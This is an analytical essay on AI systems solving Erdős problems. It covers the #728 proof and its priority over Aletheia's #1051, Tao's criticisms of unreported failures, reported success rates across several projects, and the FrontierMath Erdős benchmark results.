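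The Decoder reports that Tao regards the tradeoff as partly a selection effect, so it doesn't show that AI makes solutions worse. A model can easily be run on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions that nobody has looked for. People have time for only a few problems and are more likely to choose ones that interest them. Because people and AI try different problems, the pattern could appear even if AI were equally good at every type it tried.

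Tao's scale accurately describes what the tools were doing in January, but the tradeoff was not permanent. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine calls the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. That result was difficult and innovative, and the idea came from the model.

Three days after describing the tradeoff, Tao (2026) returned to the problem of unreported failures. Users and companies have little reason to announce that a model made no progress, and such announcements rarely spread. He said AI contributions were impressively numerous but "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum".

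Tao's last change, on 5 March, was a correction about Pomerance. In January he had said only that the AI solution's methods were similar to known ones. He now described them as "very similar" to those in Pomerance's earlier article, and noted that Pomerance had since used those methods to solve #728. He still credited the AI solution as the first to address the problem explicitly, but repeated that this was partly because the problem had been faultily worded.

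Tao's correction to the thread did not affect his claim about the result. It weakened the case for the method's originality, but he had never pressed that case. The correction came late, more than seven weeks after Pomerance told the forum on 11 January that his old argument could be adapted. Journalists who had quoted the thread in January had little reason to look at it again.

### What the press reports kept

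The Decoder's article is more careful than most, and its headline includes a warning from Tao. It keeps "more or less autonomously" and mentions the feedback. But it also describes the solution as staying true to the original question, whereas Tao's point was that the original question was wrong. (The article does mention a "tightened version" of the problem further down.)

The Decoder changes the claim about literature too. Tao wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the result had not appeared before. The article instead says that the AI had not just pulled a solution from the literature. These claims differ because a model can devise its own proof of a result that is already known. The article also leaves out the similar results and methods, so its readers would probably think the proof more original than Tao did.

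The 4 January date in The Decoder's other article is too early to include the feedback Tao mentions, because people gave that feedback in response to that day's proof.

Quanta Magazine's August article correctly reports that nobody could find prior work proving the result. It doesn't mention the second attempt, the repaired wording of #728 or Pomerance, which make up most of what Tao conceded. These omissions are reasonable in an article about Erdős problems in general.

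In a passage that Human Progress reprinted, Scientific American described most of AI's help with about 100 Erdős problems as "souped-up literature search", and said that in at least two cases a model produced an original and valid proof for a problem that had never been solved. This conveys how rare such successes were. But "never been solved" is a stronger claim than anything Tao wrote about #728, and if #728 is one of the two, "original" should be qualified with a mention of Pomerance.

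Castelvecchi (2026) is closer to Tao on this point. In the *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi writes that AI systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature, and that some of Price and Barreto's earlier solutions did the same.

### Was #728 the first?

Tao did not use the word "first" in his January post, and Sothanaphan used it only with the qualifier "regarded as". This caution was justified because an unpublished Google DeepMind solution to another Erdős problem may predate the proof of #728.

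That solution, to #1051, came from the run of Aletheia, which is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on 2 to 9 December 2025. The problem starts with an increasing sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … and asks whether the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

must be irrational (not a fraction of two whole numbers) if the sequence grows fast enough. "Fast enough" means that, from some point on, aₙ is larger than c^(2ⁿ) for some constant c above 1.

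Some condition of this kind is necessary, because the sum for the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … is exactly 1. The sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, in which each number is the square of the one before, grows fast enough. Its sum is 1/2⁶ + 1/2¹² + 1/2²⁴ + …, which in binary has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on. The gaps keep doubling, so the digits never settle into a repeating pattern and the sum is irrational.

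Aletheia proved that the answer is always yes. If the sum were a fraction p/q, then multiplying the part of the sum from the n-th term onwards by q and by the product of a₁ to aₙ would give a whole number, because the denominators of the earlier terms all divide that product. The result would also be positive, so it would be at least 1. But if aₙ grows roughly like L^(2ⁿ) for some L above 1, the product grows like L^(2·2ⁿ) while the part of the sum from the n-th term onwards shrinks like 1/L^(3·2ⁿ). The result is then roughly q/L^(2ⁿ), which eventually drops below 1, a contradiction. Most of the remaining work is to show that a sequence with a rational sum would have to grow this regularly.

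Feng and colleagues don't think any earlier human argument directly inspired this proof, though it uses a classical idea. They tentatively call it an early example of AI autonomously solving a "slightly non-trivial" Erdős problem. Mathematicians later generalized the proof in a research paper with the help of Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think. Although Feng and colleagues were assessing their own system, they judged that none of its four novel results was worth a research paper by itself.

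The solution to #1051 seems to have been found about four weeks before the solution to #728, but that date is open to question because the five mathematicians who graded the December output disagreed about whether it was correct. One marked it wrong because it justified an important deduction only by appeal to "standard comparison theorems", while the other four thought the step standard enough to accept. They still disagreed after debating it, so the published solution comes from a later run of the model, made for other purposes.

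I would side with the four, at least for comparing dates. Aristotle also had to repair errors in the argument for #728, and nobody treats those errors as a reason to deny GPT-5.2 Pro credit. But #728 had a complete Lean proof by 6 January, so nobody had to vote on whether a step was standard.

The table lists the main candidates for the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously.

| Solution | Found | Made public | Objection to calling it first |
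|---|---|---|---|
| #124, Aristotle | November 2025 | November 2025 | easier than the 1996 question |
| #1026 for n = k², Aristotle | by December 2025 | December 2025 | already in a 2016 paper |
| #652, Aletheia | 2–9 December 2025 | end of January 2026 | follows immediately from published theorems |
| #1051, Aletheia | 2–9 December 2025, if the first output counts | end of January 2026 | made public after #728 |
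| #333, GPT-5.2 Pro | by 25 December 2025 | 25 December 2025 | a 1977 theorem implies it |
| #728, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | 6 January 2026 | 6 January 2026 | #1051 may be older |

Problem #652, about distances between points in the plane, is a weaker rival to #728 than #1051 is. Aletheia's answer relied on a published theorem but cited a version that Feng and colleagues could not find. It also gave the wrong exponents, which they corrected.

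The proof of #728 was published first, by more than three weeks. Feng and colleagues had delayed their announcement to check whether their results were new. They initially counted nine novel autonomous solutions, but the number fell to four as they found earlier work or faulty problem statements. If they had announced all nine in December, they would have had to withdraw more than half. Barreto and Price posted their results much sooner, which led to the false alarm over #333 but also gave them priority for #728.

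#728 also came first by community acceptance. The forum accepted the second proof almost at once, and Tao's post made the consensus widely known before anyone outside Google DeepMind and its advisers could read the solution to #1051. But the date of acceptance depends on how busy the assessors are. By the time Tao described the backlog on his wiki, an equally good proof could have taken much longer to be accepted.

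The publication date seems the fairest basis for assigning credit, because outsiders can check it and other people can use a result only once they have seen it. Feng and colleagues accept something like this for #397. They could prove from internal logs that Aletheia came first, but were "content to cede priority". They make no such statement about #1051, where nobody else had announced a solution. The date of discovery matters more for judging what AI could do and when. By that measure, #728 did not clearly mark a new level of ability, because another company's system had probably reached a similar level a month earlier.

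By September 2026, Tao was worried about how the race to be first was affecting mathematics. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians may then stop sharing promising ideas. The forum's repair of #728 depended on people openly discussing a problem that none of them had solved.

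## How often AI solves Erdős problems, then and since

Barreto and Price gave GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems, but Quanta Magazine's account doesn't include how many the model failed to solve. One success in ten attempts would suggest that open problems were within the model's reach, while one in five hundred might only mean that the list contained an easy problem. Two projects from the same winter counted failures as well as successes.

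### One or two percent

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. According to The Decoder, it showed success rates of one to two percent in January 2026, and most of the successes were on easier problems.

Feng and colleagues arrived at a similar figure in their Aletheia study. Aletheia attempted all 700 open problems in December 2025, and its verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, narrowed these to 27 that deserved close attention, and specialists then checked the 27 for correctness and novelty. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended.

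| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers the AI verifier passed | 212 | 30% |
| Answers people could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

Depending on the choice of numerator and denominator, Aletheia's success rate was anywhere from 31.5% (63 of 200) to 0.6% (4 of 700).

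Fifty of the 63 correct answers were worthless because they settled questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Aletheia wasn't given the conventions on Bloom's site, so it often had to guess what a technical term meant. For example, the "convolution" of two functions f and g of the whole numbers can mean the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, or over all pairs with ab = n. A question can be hard under one reading and trivial under the other. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition.

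This probably happened partly because a system is more likely to find a proof under an easy reading of a problem than under a hard one, so easy readings will be overrepresented among its correct answers. If Aletheia had solved #728 as Erdős printed it, by setting a equal to n, that answer would have belonged with the 50.

The 5 February version of the study moved #935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries, so four of the 13 useful answers were new solutions and nine were already in the literature. Aletheia identified the published solution for five of the nine, and for the other four it produced a solution that people later found in print. Two of the four new solutions settled only one part of a multi-part problem. So 13 out of 700 measures how often Aletheia could close an entry on the website, which is easier than proving something new.

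The figure may be too low in another respect, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some of them could have been right. One run of one system also doesn't show everything that AI could do at the time. Problem #728 was still listed as open in December, so it must have been among the 700, but it isn't among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it a month later, though it had the advantage of the repaired wording.

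By early February, Feng and colleagues listed ten Erdős problems that AI had autonomously solved, in full or in part, with apparently new arguments. That is 1.4% of the 700, and it includes #281, whose answer was already implicit in older theorems. The list covered every AI system they knew of, so the low success rate was not specific to Aletheia.

### A problem that experts had tried

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Tao describing AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The same month, Price obtained a solution to problem #1196, which mathematicians rated well above the solution to #728.

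The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave every such set a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a, which is about 0.91 for this example. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher. Erdős also guessed that the maximum score falls to 1 as the smallest member grows. Lichtman had also tried to prove this but got stuck.

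Price knew none of this history. He gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The solution took just over 80 minutes, according to Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026).

Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on #1196 started with the same standard steps. The model started with a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. Tao and Lichtman saw further uses for the idea. They shortened the proof and in May published a paper on it with Price, Barreto and others. The proof of #728 did not use a new approach, and the problem had no record of failed attempts.

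However, the failed attempts may have made #1196 look harder than it was. Tao thought people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and that the problem was perhaps easier than expected. He also considered its long-term significance undecided.

The single prompt is not evidence of a high success rate either. Price told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes" to see what the AI came up with. The success rate depends on how many problems he tried this way.

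### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem that was widely considered important. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. The corners of a unit square, for example, form four such pairs. Points in a suitably scaled grid give somewhat more than n pairs when n is large. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows.

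The model found a counterexample. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of n points, with n arbitrarily large, that have at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the construction comes from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. Nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before.

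Nine mathematicians checked and explained the proof. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, "without any hesitation". People then used related techniques on other questions. For example, Bloom and three colleagues disproved a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says roughly that a finite set must have many different sums or many different products.

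Adamczewski and Bloom put the solutions to problems #146 and #183 in the same class. All three problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. Bloom had previously criticized using his website as a measure of AI progress because so many of the solved problems were obscure. He and Adamczewski call these three solutions "a watershed moment".

### Tao's criticisms of the evidence

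A famous solution doesn't show how often a system succeeds. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, Tao said that most of the evidence about AI and mathematics came from outside controlled scientific conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much human help the system had or how far the problem overlapped with earlier literature. AI companies also have commercial reasons to publicize impressive results. Tao added that people sometimes confuse whether AI can do something with whether they want it to.

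He wrote the general claim about AI's abilities as a template, in which some tools will accomplish some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. People who argue about whether "AI can do mathematics" may have filled in these blanks differently. For #728, the tools were two existing AI systems, the task was a minor problem, the supervision was mainly a correction to the question, and the success rate is unknown.

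OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), a collection of results from an internal version of its Astra model, also does not report how many problems the model failed to solve. Three of the results solved Erdős problems. Willison (2026) notes that each result cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of an existing model, but that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution.

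Tao cited First Proof as an example of better evidence. In that project, seven of ten unpublished research problems received at least one good AI solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had produced each one. But a 70% success rate on these problems doesn't imply a similar rate on Erdős problems, because the contributors already had short proofs of all ten. An open problem may have no short proof, and its conjecture may be false.

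In May, another team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had resolved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements in Lean, some of which covered only parts or variants of a problem. The nine successes came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The selection also depended on what volunteers had happened to formalize, not on which problems mattered.

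### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark largely to meet Tao's criticisms. It contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the most interesting and apparently difficult of the 652 open problems on his site, requiring that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Problem #728 would probably not have qualified, but the benchmark includes a difficult related problem, Graham's $1,000 question about central binomial coefficients that share no factor with 105.

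Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. This requirement makes the results reliable, but a model that finds a correct argument still fails if it runs out of money while formalizing it.

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark on 1 September, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved two of its conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved none, nor had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

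GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem #1, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the solution because its true cost, $405, exceeded the limit. Epoch AI had accidentally let the model overspend because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. Epoch AI had instead metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high.

Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets of them have the same sum. Powers of 2 work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is one smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there are sets whose largest member is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

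At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of 2 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and 0 out of 68 with a rate as high as 5%. The headline scores alone therefore can't show that GPT-6 Astra was better than the other four models.

GPT-6 Astra disproved #74, a question about coloring infinite graphs, in all six of its attempts. It also proved #126, about the prime factors of sums, in all four of its attempts. Each of the ten solutions cost less than $300. The other four models failed at both problems.

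The repeated attempts also show that GPT-6 Astra's chance of success varied by problem, rather than being 3% on each. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, including some with larger budgets, it solved five problems at least once and succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at them. All 172 of its completed attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. For most problems, a second or third try made no difference. Success probably depended mainly on the problem in January too, when the few successes clustered around easier problems.

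Failed attempts also raise the cost per solution. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, which Adamczewski and Bloom estimate at about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five solutions, at about $44,000 each. These figures exclude the time experts need to understand the proofs.

### The count by late October

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in two months, according to Epoch AI's running count, although the list was chosen for its difficulty. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI in October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts, so it is not a benchmark score.

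*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyzes the October release, which covered much more than Erdős problems. An internal OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 open problems from across mathematics and produced results on 372. Of these, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

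In the release, OpenAI addressed one of Tao's criticisms by disclosing how many problems the model had attempted. Other criticisms still apply, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Some of the most important results also required a different procedure from the rest, so the average cost is a poor guide to theirs.

| Date | System | Problems attempted | Solved | Share |
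|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Aletheia | 700 open Erdős problems | 13, including 4 new solutions | 1.9%, or 0.6% new |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's Lean agent | 353 formal statements from Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 68 difficult Erdős conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | about 4,000 open problems in many fields | 372, about 234 of them in full | 9%, or 6% in full |

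The last column understates progress because the problems became much harder. Aletheia attempted everything on Bloom's site, including questions that nobody had seriously studied, and most of its 13 successes were solutions already in print. GPT-6 Astra attempted only problems whose solution would be a notable result, and its two successes were both new. The easiest problems had also been solved by then. The site listed 483 problems as solved when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, and 565 in August, according to Quanta Magazine. A model from December 2025 would presumably have solved almost none of the remaining problems.

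### Early sign or neglected problem?

In November 2026, Liu called the January Erdős solutions low-hanging fruit and gave #728 as an example of a problem that was "open but minor" and was solved with known methods. The evidence supports this. Pomerance had published most of the method eleven years earlier, the problem's faulty wording had kept people from the real question, and success rates at the time suggest that AI solved the easy problems and failed at nearly all the others. Feng and colleagues concluded that the right expert could easily have solved nearly all the open questions Aletheia answered. They did not say this of #728, but Pomerance's quick reply to the forum suggests it is true there too.

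One could object that many problems on the site were just as neglected in 2025, and AI had not been solving them. That October, GPT-5 found only solutions that were already in the literature. Three months later, a newer model wrote a proof that nobody could find in print. On this view, the ease of #728 does not matter, because an improving system will solve the easiest open problems first.

The objection is sound, but it relies on the sequence of results rather than on #728, and in January that sequence was short. A model that could solve only neglected problems would have produced the same proof as one a few months from solving famous ones. According to The Decoder, Tao thought at the time that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach. That was reasonable given a success rate of one or two percent on easy problems, but the unit distance result made it outdated within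 four months.

*From Solvers to Research* cites the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin as another expert who quickly changed his mind. In an interview published in December 2025, he considered AI useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. According to Liu, Alpöge released the proof as a Lean formalization, reportedly about 17 million lines long.

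In both #728 and the later, harder results, the model took a tool that mathematicians already had and used it on a question where nobody had successfully applied it. The tool for #728 came from an article about the same binomial coefficients. For #1196, it came from related areas of number theory, and for the unit distance problem, it came from a distant branch of mathematics. The models became able to connect ideas that were further apart, which nobody could have known from #728.
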